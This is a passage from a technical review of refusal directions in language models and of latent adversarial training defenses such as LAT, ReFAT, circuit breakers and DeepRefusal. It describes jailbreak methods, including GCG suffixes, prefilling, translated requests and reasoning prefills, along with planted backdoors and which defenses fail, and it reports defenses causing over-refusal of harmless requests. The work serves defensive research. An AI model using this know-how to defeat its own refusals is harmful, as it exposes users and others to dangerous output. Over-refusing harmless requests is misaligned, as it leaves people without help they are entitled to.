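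The success rates of all four attacks fell steeply on all three models. Yu and colleagues conclude that restoring the refusal direction effectively disabled the attacks, and they take this as causal support for a universal mechanism.

The test lacks two controls that this conclusion needs. The first is a random direction. In a similar test by Ball and colleagues, subtracting random vectors stopped 29 to 43 percent of the jailbreaks that otherwise succeeded, so some of the drop may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

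The second is a set of harmless requests, because an edit that makes a model refuse every request would stop every jailbreak, however it worked. The same concern applies to Ball and colleagues' subtraction.

Yu and colleagues checked the quality of the models' answers, but the results are hard to interpret because the paper labels them inconsistently. On Llama-3-8B, the MMLU score went from 65.9 to 65.5, and the score on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation, went from 7.24 to 7.07. Yu and colleagues attribute the new scores to restoring the direction in the text, but in the table they use the abbreviation for removing it. If the scores come from restoration, the model could converse normally with a high refusal component, which conflicts with Arditi and colleagues' finding that adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests. If they come from removal, the paper has no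 evidence on whether restored models still answer harmless requests.

MMLU's multiple-choice format would make it a poor check for unwanted refusals in either case. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refuse multiple-choice questions, even ones they usually refuse without the answer choices. A better control would wrap harmless requests in the same jailbreak text and restore the component on those prompts too. If the model answered the harmless requests and refused the harmful ones, restoring the component would not simply be making it refuse every request.

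### Many directions that control refusal

Averaging activations on harmful and harmless requests gives only one direction for each layer and token position, so it would miss any others that control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions by starting from a random vector and adjusting it by gradient descent toward three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. On Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the resulting directions were about as good at disabling refusal as the ordinary refusal direction. On average, they also caused a 40 percent smaller loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

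The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. They trained several perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ so that every combination with non-negative weights would control refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This region is a cone. For example, two vectors along the horizontal and vertical axes produce the upper-right quarter of the plane. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed each one in turn. All the tested models had cones of up to five dimensions, although the least effective directions became even less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

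A cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, since perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers. The researchers found that removing one direction perpendicular to the ordinary refusal direction also weakened the ordinary one in later layers, and that removing the ordinary one weakened the other. Two such directions might disturb the same mechanism.

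They therefore trained directions to meet a stricter condition they call representational independence, in which removing either direction leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal better than random vectors, though each new one tended to be weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more raised it above the rate for the ordinary refusal direction. Removing several ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not produce this increase, so the independent directions seem to capture different parts of refusal.

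The next experiment matters most for latent adversarial training because it changed only the prompt. The researchers modified GCG to search for suffixes that both produce a compliant answer and suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes greatly weakened that direction and jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. An attacker with the model's gradients can therefore weaken a second refusal direction through the prompt alone. But the researchers didn't report what happened to the ordinary direction, so the suffixes may have needed to suppress both.

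The search may also have missed some mechanisms. The researchers trained all the directions toward the same example answers, which they had produced by removing or adding the ordinary refusal direction. They acknowledge that using the same answers may have limited how different the directions could be.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including help with crimes, hate speech, professional advice, requests too vague to answer, and requests for things a model can't do. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

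Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Each made Gemma refuse 92 to 100 percent of harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, a direction from vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, while directions from safety refusals produced warnings about harm. But at these strengths the models refuse nearly everything, so other differences between the directions would be hard to detect. Directions from some categories unrelated to safety did raise refusals more gradually as the strength increased.

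Removing the directions revealed bigger differences. The researchers counted how many correct refusals turned into answers on a test set covering all the categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime-related requests | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Vague requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

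The low numbers for general safety refusals are hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. There, removing that direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left 30 to 50 percent of refusals in the categories unrelated to safety. Many refusals remained in both results, so a direction computed from one kind of request can miss much of what produces refusal on others.

However, the mixture is a single direction, and removing it worked broadly. This is consistent with a common component that each category's direction only partly captures. If 11 unit vectors all have cosines of 0.5 with each other, their average has a cosine of about 0.74 with each, so it is closer to every category than any two categories are to each other. The paper's analysis of finer-grained features also supports this interpretation, since it found a small core of features common to many categories and others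 specific to a topic or style.

This is a practical problem for ReFAT because the direction it removes depends on the requests used to compute it. The paper also cites 2026 research by Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. With such backups, a model could keep refusing after losing a signal it normally relies on.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

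Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their refusal direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Adding their harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals directly, without reversing the model's judgment of harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model may refuse a request it judges harmless.

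A replication by Reblitz-Richardson supports this only in part, because its causal evidence comes from one model. Adding a harmfulness direction while models judged requests flipped 33 percent of judgments on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23 percent at first, but none in a repeat that matched the size of the edit and included random directions as a control.

If recognition and refusal are separate, a jailbreak can break the connection between them without damaging either. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a pattern like this in translated requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success rose from about 8 percent in widely used languages to over 70 percent in less common ones. Linear probes could still tell harmful from harmless requests in all but the rarest languages, but the activations often did not reach far enough along the refusal direction to trigger refusal.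 When non-Latin languages were instead spelled phonetically in Latin letters, the evidence of harm itself broke down earlier in the model. The success rates call for some caution because they count any coherent answer that isn't a refusal, including unhelpful ones.

Restoring the refusal component would probably stop both kinds of attack, but the attacks pose different problems for training. A translated request leaves evidence of harm in the activations, and a model could learn to use that evidence to refuse. When an attack disrupts the evidence, training with the refusal direction removed gives the model no other signal to learn from.

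### Reasoning models

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, so refusal can also depend on that reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. They steered the model by subtracting a refusal direction computed at the end of the user's request, and varied what happened to the reasoning. The figures for steered runs come from the layer where steering worked best.

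| Reasoning available to the model | Steering during the answer | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Its original reasoning | No | 0% |
| Its original reasoning | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| New reasoning written under steering | No | 48% |

The original reasoning partly counteracts the steering, since compliance rises from 39 to 70 percent without that reasoning. Steering along one direction reverses nearly all refusals when it is applied to the reasoning too. In the last row, which is the most relevant to text attacks, the model had already written compliant reasoning and gave a harmful answer 48 percent of the time without any intervention on its activations. The researchers did not measure the refusal signal in that condition, so the reasoning text alone may have lowered it.

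In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed refusals while keeping the answers coherent. A direction from the end of the prompt reversed 4 percent of refusals, and one from the last token of the reasoning reversed none. A third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson had more success writing the start of the model's reasoning and arguing there that a harmful request was acceptable. The model then complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when the test was repeated. This method requires control over the model's reasoning, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have.

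Each study tested only one model, so these results can't establish how reasoning models refuse in general. But they show that a test can miss much of what determines whether a model refuses if it edits activations only at the end of the prompt.

### Why the results do not carry over to a retrained model

A direction that is necessary and sufficient for refusal in one set of weights may not be after adversarial training, which changes the weights. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal component exceeds 5. Its activations also contain a second measure of harm, which doesn't affect whether it refuses. Developers then train it to refuse with the refusal component removed, and it learns to refuse whenever either the component or the second measure exceeds 5.

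| Prompt | Refusal component | Other evidence of harm | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 9 | 8 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Jailbreak A | 2 | 8 | Complies | Refuses |
| Jailbreak B | 2 | 3 | Complies | Complies |
| Harmless request | 2 | 3 | Complies | Complies |

In the original model, the refusal component passes every test. Setting it to 2 stops all refusals, and setting it to 9 makes the model refuse any prompt. Restoring it stops both jailbreaks, so the restoration test doesn't distinguish them, but retraining protects only against Jailbreak A. Training the model to be more cautious wouldn't solve the problem, because Jailbreak B matches the harmless request on both measures, so any rule based on those measures that blocks one also blocks the other.

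A restoration test on the original model therefore can't show that a retrained model has no other easy route to harmful output. Some evidence suggests that text can produce something like Jailbreak B. CodeAttack lowered both harmfulness and refusal in Chua and colleagues' measurements, and Wollschläger and colleagues set out to find suffixes that suppress a second refusal direction, and found them.

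The restoration test supports a narrower claim about models without such training. If missing controls don't explain the result, the four attacks succeeded only because the refusal component was low, and the rest of the refusal mechanism still worked. Keeping the component high would then stop them. But keeping it high on every prompt would probably make the model refuse many harmless requests. Raising it only on harmful prompts requires recognizing them despite the jailbreak, which is the problem the defense was supposed to solve.

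## Training models against perturbed activations

The argument for LAT has to be tested by attacking models trained against perturbed activations, because tests on an ordinary model can't show how it will behave once training has changed its weights. The training methods differ mainly in how they choose the perturbation. LAT searches for a damaging one within a size limit, while ReFAT removes the refusal direction from the activations instead of searching.

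### How LAT works

Casper and colleagues split a model at one of its layers. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns those activations into an output. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the desired output, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation for example $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the greatest length it may have. Each round of training has three steps:

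1. Run the inputs through $f$ and record the activations.
2. Search for a perturbation by projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shrinks it back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it becomes longer.
3. Hold the perturbation fixed and adjust the weights so that the model gives the desired output despite it.

Suppose the perturbation's length is limited to 1 and the perturbation starts at (0.6, 0.6). A gradient step of (0.4, 0.2) takes it to (1.0, 0.8), which has length 1.28. The method then shrinks it to (0.78, 0.62) and takes the next step from there.

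Without a limit on the perturbation's size, the search could replace the activations with those of a completely different request. This limit is hard to choose. With images, developers can allow only changes too small for people to notice, but activations have no comparable standard. Casper and colleagues write that they could not choose the size in a principled way, and that results also depended on which layer they perturbed.

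Their version of LAT is untargeted, meaning it searches for perturbations that make the desired output less likely, without aiming for any particular bad one. They tested it on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-chat, and compared it with perturbing the inputs (or, for text, the embeddings). On images, LAT gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

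The results on Llama-2 were mixed. The researchers planted backdoors, trigger words that make a model produce a preset output, and then trained the model on clean data with each method to see whether the backdoors faded. LAT removed them better than embedding perturbations did on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of both methods made a backdoor stronger. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

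### Searching for harmful answers

Sheshadri and colleagues introduced targeted LAT, in which the search aims for a specific harmful answer. For each harmful request $x$, they had a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The search looks for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely, by minimizing

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

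The weight update then minimizes the same expression with the two answers swapped:

$$L_{\text{defense}} = -\log P(c \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(r \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

A further term, computed without any perturbation, penalizes changes in how the model answers harmless requests. The researchers perturbed only the prompt's token positions, at four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit.

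The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with a combination of LAT, refusal training and perturbations of the input embeddings, then attacked it in six ways. Direct requests and PAIR need only text access. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer, which is possible with open models and some commercial interfaces. AutoPrompt and GCG use the model's gradients to search for attack text. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers, and the researchers strengthened it with GCG.

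| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding perturbations and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 1) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Answers harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
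| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The full method had the lowest success rate, or tied for it, under every attack, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 percentage points. Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, and the comparison can't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding perturbations. The researchers also tested embedding perturbations without LAT on Llama-2-7B. These alone cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7 to 3.0 percent and GCG's from 16.8 to 1.9 percent, which left little room for LAT to improve the results.

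Attack success rates also depend heavily on which automated grader judges the answers. With a second grader, PAIR's success rate on the original Llama-3 was 54.0 percent instead of 8.9 percent, and GCG's was 59.6 percent instead of 19.7 percent. The defenses ranked similarly with both graders, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

The researchers also tried to jailbreak the trained Llama-3 model by hand. They found this fairly difficult but succeeded, for instance by presenting a request as curiosity about something from a history class. This approach needs only text access, and it is hard to train against because students do ask such questions, so a model that refused them all would reject many harmless requests.

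Untargeted LAT damaged general performance less than targeted LAT did. It was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, but much less robust against prefilling and GCG.

Another experiment in the study gives evidence on whether LAT removes harmful capabilities or only hides them. The researchers trained models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them for up to 20 steps on two examples of the forgotten material. This recovered 74.7 percent of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 59.9 percent in models trained with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but an attacker who could fine-tune the weights could still recover most of it.

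### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, act on the harmful answer instead of the refusal. Their method trains a copy of the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a different direction from the original's, while its activations on harmless text stay where they were:

$$L = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big)_{\text{harmful}} + c_r \,\|h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}\|_{\text{harmless}}$$

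The first term falls to zero once the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. During training, the weight $c_s$ shrinks and $c_r$ grows. Training includes no inner search for perturbations. If a jailbreak gets the trained model to begin a harmful answer, the answer tends to become incoherent.

On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of GCG from 44.5 to 2.5 percent, of PAIR from 18.7 to 7.5 percent, and of prefilling from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. The refusal rate for harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. Like LAT, the method works on activations, but it depends less on jailbreaks sharing a mechanism because it assumes only that harmful answers produce similar activations. The researchers limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

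### How ReFAT works

ReFAT, by Yu and colleagues, calculates its perturbation instead of searching for one. Every four training steps, it computes a new refusal direction for each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction moves as the weights change. On half of the harmful examples, it removes that direction from the activations in the later layers and trains the model to refuse anyway. It trains the model to refuse the other half with the direction left in place. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests normally, including 150 that sound harmful.

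The paper is unclear about what "removes" means during training. The text describes removing the component along the refusal direction, but the pseudocode subtracts the entire difference in means, $r$. In the earlier two-number example, ablation moves the request at (10, 5) to (4, −3), which has no component along the direction. Subtracting $r = (3, 4)$ moves it to (7, 1), which still has a component of 5. If the code matches the pseudocode, an average harmful request ends up with the same component along this direction as an average harmless one, but some requests still stand out. The model could then learn to refuse by using the remaining signal.

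Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. They calculated success rates by averaging the verdicts of three automated judges.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.24 | 6.54 | 6.98 |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Plain harmful request | 10.4% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
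| GCG | 27.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 53.3% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

ReFAT's biggest advantage is in the last row, where the attack removes the refusal direction. The LAT model still gave harmful answers to 45.0 percent of requests, almost as many as the original model, while the ReFAT model did so for only 10.4 percent. ReFAT trains against this attack, which also requires control of the activations, so this result is the least informative about new text jailbreaks.

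LAT and ReFAT were closer on the text attacks. LAT did better against GCG and ReFAT against PAIR. Attack success averaged over the four text attacks was 9.0 percent for LAT and 7.8 percent for ReFAT. AutoDAN and the human-written jailbreaks add little to the comparison, because both succeeded less often on the original model than asking directly.

The comparison also isn't controlled, since the LAT and ReFAT models were trained on different data. The difference in compute is clearer. Each training step takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the network with LAT, but on average only 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass with ReFAT.

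ReFAT also reduced attack success on two models with weaker original safeguards, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, but some attacks still succeeded more often on Mistral-7B. There, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 77.4 to 28.5 percent and PAIR's from 69.7 to 21.8 percent. On Gemma-7B, all four text attacks ended below 12 percent.

Yu and colleagues' comparison with 99 random vectors is weak support for skipping the search, because a direction can easily have a larger effect than all 99 without being close to the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, and the best of 99 has a cosine of about 0.04. If a small perturbation's effect is roughly proportional to its cosine with the most damaging direction, a vector with a cosine of 0.05 would usually have a larger effect than all 99, even though its effect would be only a twentieth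 of the worst case.

Some GCG prompts broke the ReFAT model by drawing it into Italian or slang, which is consistent with gaps in coverage. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied text. That might close the gaps they found, but developers would have to anticipate which kinds of variety matter.

### A toy example of what each method covers

Suppose a model has two-number activations and refuses whenever the score $w \cdot h$ exceeds 2. A harmful request has the activation $h = (1, 1)$, and the first number is the refusal feature that jailbreaks usually suppress. The smallest shift in the activation that ends the refusal has length

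$$d = \frac{w \cdot h - 2}{\|w\|}$$

The table compares three possible weight vectors $w$, all of length $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.16), so that none gains an advantage just by having larger weights.

| Weights $w$ | Score on (1, 1) | Smallest shift that ends refusal | Score with the first number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 (complies) |
| (0, 3.16) | 3.16 | 0.37 | 3.16 (refuses) |
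| (2.24, 2.24) | 4.47 | 0.78 | 2.24 (refuses) |

The weights (3, 1) depend mostly on the refusal feature, so removing it ends the refusal. The weights (0, 3.16) don't use that feature, so the refusal continues without it, but they are the easiest to defeat because a shift of only 0.37 along the second number is enough. The weights (2.24, 2.24) use both numbers, and with them the refusal continues after the feature is removed and is the hardest to defeat.

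Training that rewarded only refusal after the removal would favor (0, 3.16), which has the highest remaining score. ReFAT reduces this risk by leaving the direction in place on half its examples, but its training doesn't search for the small shift along the second number.

LAT with a limit of 0.7 would accept only (2.24, 2.24). With a limit of 0.5, it would also accept (3, 1), which fails when someone removes the refusal feature, because this shifts the activation by 1. LAT therefore covers every direction up to a certain distance, while ReFAT covers a longer shift in one direction. The example illustrates the logic but is not evidence about real models, which have thousands of dimensions and many layers.

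### Removing the direction at random places

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced, changes ReFAT in two ways. It computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed, and it removes that direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions:

$$h' = h - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Here $Q_l$ controls whether to intervene at layer $l$, and $M_{l,t}$ controls whether to intervene at position $t$ in that layer. Each is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so DeepRefusal removes the direction at about a quarter of the layer-position pairs. The positions cover both the prompt and the answer. DeepRefusal also trains on examples in which the answer starts with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and then switches to a refusal.

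Xie and colleagues tested these two components separately on Llama-3-8B. For the last column, they recomputed the refusal direction for each trained model and removed it.

| Training on Llama-3-8B | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 58.8% | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| With harmful answer openings | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
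| With the direction removed at random | 5.2% | 50.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Removing the direction in training gave almost no protection against prefilling, and it stopped GCG only when combined with the harmful openings. But on its own it cut CodeAttack's success rate from 58.8 to 5.2 percent. This is some of the best evidence for LAT. CodeAttack needs only text access and wasn't used in the training, and Chua and colleagues found that it weakened both the harmfulness and refusal signals in a related Llama model. The trained model must therefore respond to some other sign of harm.

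On Mistral-7B, however, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5 percent of the time against DeepRefusal, compared with 77.5 percent after ordinary refusal training and 15.4 percent with circuit breakers. DeepRefusal nearly eliminated the same attack on Llama-3, so its success on that model is a poor guide to how well the method generalizes.

Llama-2-7B had a different weakness. Removing the original model's refusal direction never made the defended version give a harmful answer, but removing a direction computed on the defended version did so 36.9 percent of the time. The new weights had their own vulnerable direction, and training with a fixed direction did not protect against its removal.

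DeepRefusal did better on the language problem that Yu and colleagues found. Harmful requests translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi or Malayalam succeeded on at most 5.9 percent of attempts across four defended models. The undefended Llama-3 answered 20 to 29 percent, depending on the language. However, these were direct translations, while the prompts that broke ReFAT came from a search for weaknesses.

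Randomly removing the direction also increased over-refusal. On 200 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the Llama-3 model refused 20.0 percent with no removal, 28.5 percent at the chosen removal probability of 0.5, and 49.5 percent when the direction was removed everywhere. Its MT-Bench score was 5.94, down from the original model's 6.89.

In Xie and colleagues' Llama-3 tests, the LAT model stopped every prefilling attack and held GCG to a 2.0 percent success rate. CodeAttack, which needs only text access, still succeeded on 49.2 percent of requests, down from 87.1 percent on the original model. Removing the refusal direction worked 91.0 percent of the time on the LAT model and 92.5 percent on the original, which confirms Yu and colleagues' finding that LAT offers little protection against this attack. This may be because LAT perturbs only four layers, and only at the prompt's positions.

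They also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and got much worse results than Yu and colleagues. Removing the refusal direction from that model worked 75.8 percent of the time. But prefilling also worked 76.2 percent of the time, even though every other version trained on harmful answer openings resisted it. Something else may have gone wrong with that run, so it is weak evidence against ReFAT.

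### Removing fewer dimensions and correcting over-refusal

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses over-refusal more directly with a method called LATPC. The method compares harmful and harmless requests in pairs and keeps only the coordinates of the refusal direction where the difference between the two is most consistent across pairs. During training, it subtracts this trimmed vector from the activations of harmful requests. When the model is in use, it uses a classifier to identify harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and shifts their activations toward those of ordinary harmless requests.

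The table compares the main methods on Llama-3-8B. The random-search attack looks for tokens to add to a prompt template without using the model's gradients. The table gives its results on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and the PAIR results on HarmBench. The last column shows refusals on 130 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | Random search, HarmBench | Random search, AdvBench | Over-refusal |
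|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4% | 91.8% | 76.0% | 10.0% |
| Untargeted LAT | 39.0% | 85.5% | 77.0% | 37.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 11.3% | 12.9% | 67.0% | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 23.9% | 88.1% | 65.0% | 29.2% |
| LATPC | 17.0% | 13.8% | 63.0% | 26.2% |

On HarmBench, targeted LAT and LATPC appear to stop most random-search attacks, but on AdvBench the same attack succeeds against every model at least 63 percent of the time. A developer who tested only on HarmBench would have greatly overestimated both defenses.

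Over-refusal also depends on the test. Targeted LAT refused 44.6 percent of the prompts here. But Yu and colleagues found that it answered 98.0 percent of another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and Sheshadri and colleagues reported that it answered 99.8 percent of the requests in their own harmless set. On the harder test used here, all four defenses refused far more than the original model's 10.0 percent, which is a serious problem if "durable" includes avoiding heavy over-refusal.

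The LATPC paper reports two different over-refusal rates for LATPC on Llama-3. A second table gives the rate as 36.2 percent, ten points higher than the first, and the paper's text matches the second table. If the higher figure is correct, LATPC refuses more harmless requests than ReFAT does.

Training also accounts for only part of LATPC's success against random search on HarmBench with Llama-3. Removing the run-time correction raised the attack's success rate from 13.8 to 67.9 percent. This is odd, because a correction that makes requests look more harmless should make refusal less likely. On Mistral-7B, the correction raised the attack's success rate from 10.7 to 26.4 percent, as expected. Until someone explains the Llama-3 result, it is weak evidence on whether training against a missing refusal direction works.

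### Training against more varied perturbations

Chen and colleagues object that earlier methods bring out only one kind of harmful behavior at a time. They try to cover several kinds without using harmful answers as targets for the search. They add several vectors of fixed length, one at a time, to an early layer at every token position. For each vector, they measure the average shift it causes in a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. These average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$. The search then adjusts the vectors to maximize the nuclear norm of $C$, the sum of its singular values.

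This quantity is large when each vector causes a big, consistent shift and the shifts differ from one another. For example, two identical shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two perpendicular ones have a norm of 2. The search can therefore reach a higher value by finding a second effect instead of repeating the first. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under every vector and to answer harmless ones as it did originally.

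Chen and colleagues evaluated the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They report better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals, and their perturbations produced answers with a wider range of meanings than earlier methods did. This addresses a weakness of ReFAT but doesn't guarantee full coverage. Each perturbation adds the same vector at every position, while a text jailbreak can change each position differently. The nuclear norm also rewards large shifts whether or not text could cause similar ones.

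*Steering Beyond the Support*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses a similar search for a different kind of defense. It simulates jailbroken activations without using any jailbreak prompts, then trains a steering mechanism to push them back toward refusal while the model runs. Across three models and six classical families of jailbreak, attack success was mostly below 5 percent. As training continued, the simulated activations also covered more of the subspace that real jailbreaks occupy. Measuring this coverage directly checks whether the perturbations match activations that text can produce, which most work on LAT doesn't do, but the check is limited to known jailbreaks.

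### Reducing the cost

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight steps of LAT's inner search take up about two-thirds of the computation. They reduce this by running the search on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons removed from certain components. They also train the defense with less computation using LAT-ReFT, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to the activations, with 0.0118 percent as many parameters as the full model. Together, these changes reduced computation per step by 29.6 percent on average, with a moderate loss of robustness.

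The experiments used language models that classify text rather than chat models that refuse requests, but one result is relevant to both. Correcting activations only at the last token did not stop attacks that added several tokens. Suppose the last token takes 60 percent of its information from itself and 40 percent from an earlier token that the attacker controls. Even a perfect correction at the last token leaves 40 percent of the next attention step exposed to the attacker. Robustness improved when the researchers corrected a window of tokens and did so before the final layers. A defense for chat models would face the same problem if it protected only the point where the model usually decides whether to refuse.

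### Which defenses faced an adaptive attacker

Running GCG or PAIR on the defended model is not enough to make an attack adaptive. Both adjust their prompts using the model's responses or gradients, but their objective is the same however the model was trained. The evaluations of these defenses came closest to adaptive testing in the following ways.

| Defense | Closest to an adaptive test | Access needed | Result |
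|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted LAT | Its developers looked for jailbreaks by hand | Text | Found some; no success rate |
| Circuit breakers | Optimized input embeddings | Embeddings | 9.6% on Llama-3-8B |
| ReFAT | Removed the refusal direction | Activations | 10.4% on Llama-3-8B |
| DeepRefusal | Recomputed the refusal direction on the defended model | Activations | 0.2% on Llama-3-8B, 36.9% on Llama-2-7B |
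| LATPC | Random search, which Yi and colleagues call an "adaptive attack" | Text | 13.8% or 63.0% on Llama-3-8B |

DeepRefusal has the clearest adaptive test, because the attacker uses the trained model to find a new direction to remove. Xie and colleagues also tried removing two other kinds of refusal direction, following Wollschläger and colleagues, and neither attack got any harmful answers from the Llama-3 model. But these attacks require control of the activations, and they don't test whether someone could write a prompt that avoids the defense.

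The random-search attack on LATPC is a general method that other researchers published in 2024, before LATPC existed. Chen and colleagues list seven text attacks in their evaluation, and *Steering Beyond the Support* reports on six attack families. All of these attacks are established methods developed for other models.

The low success rates for text attacks therefore mostly measure how well existing jailbreaks work when their inventors had not seen the target model. A capable attacker who knows the defense can run all of those jailbreaks and also design new ones, so these rates are closer to the minimum such an attacker would achieve than to the maximum. The manual search on the LAT model was the only text attack by people who knew the defense, and it succeeded.

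## What adversarial training does to the refusal direction

In an ordinary chat model, removing one direction from the activations is often enough to stop refusals. Adversarial training changes the weights, so that direction may no longer control refusal afterwards. Researchers can check by computing the refusal direction again on the trained model, removing it, and counting how many harmful requests the model still refuses. Training could change refusal in three ways, each with different consequences for an attacker:

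- Refusal could concentrate in fewer dimensions. An attacker who can edit activations would have a better target than before, and a text attacker would need to suppress only one signal.
- It could move to a different direction or layer. Attacks built for the original model would fail, but an attacker who can inspect the trained model could look for the new direction.
- It could spread over many dimensions, any of which is enough to trigger refusal. An attacker would have to suppress all of them at once.

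Only spreading refusal across multiple directions would hold up against someone who studies the trained model. Training could also combine changes, for example by moving refusal to a new direction and concentrating it there.

### LAT on Llama-2-7B

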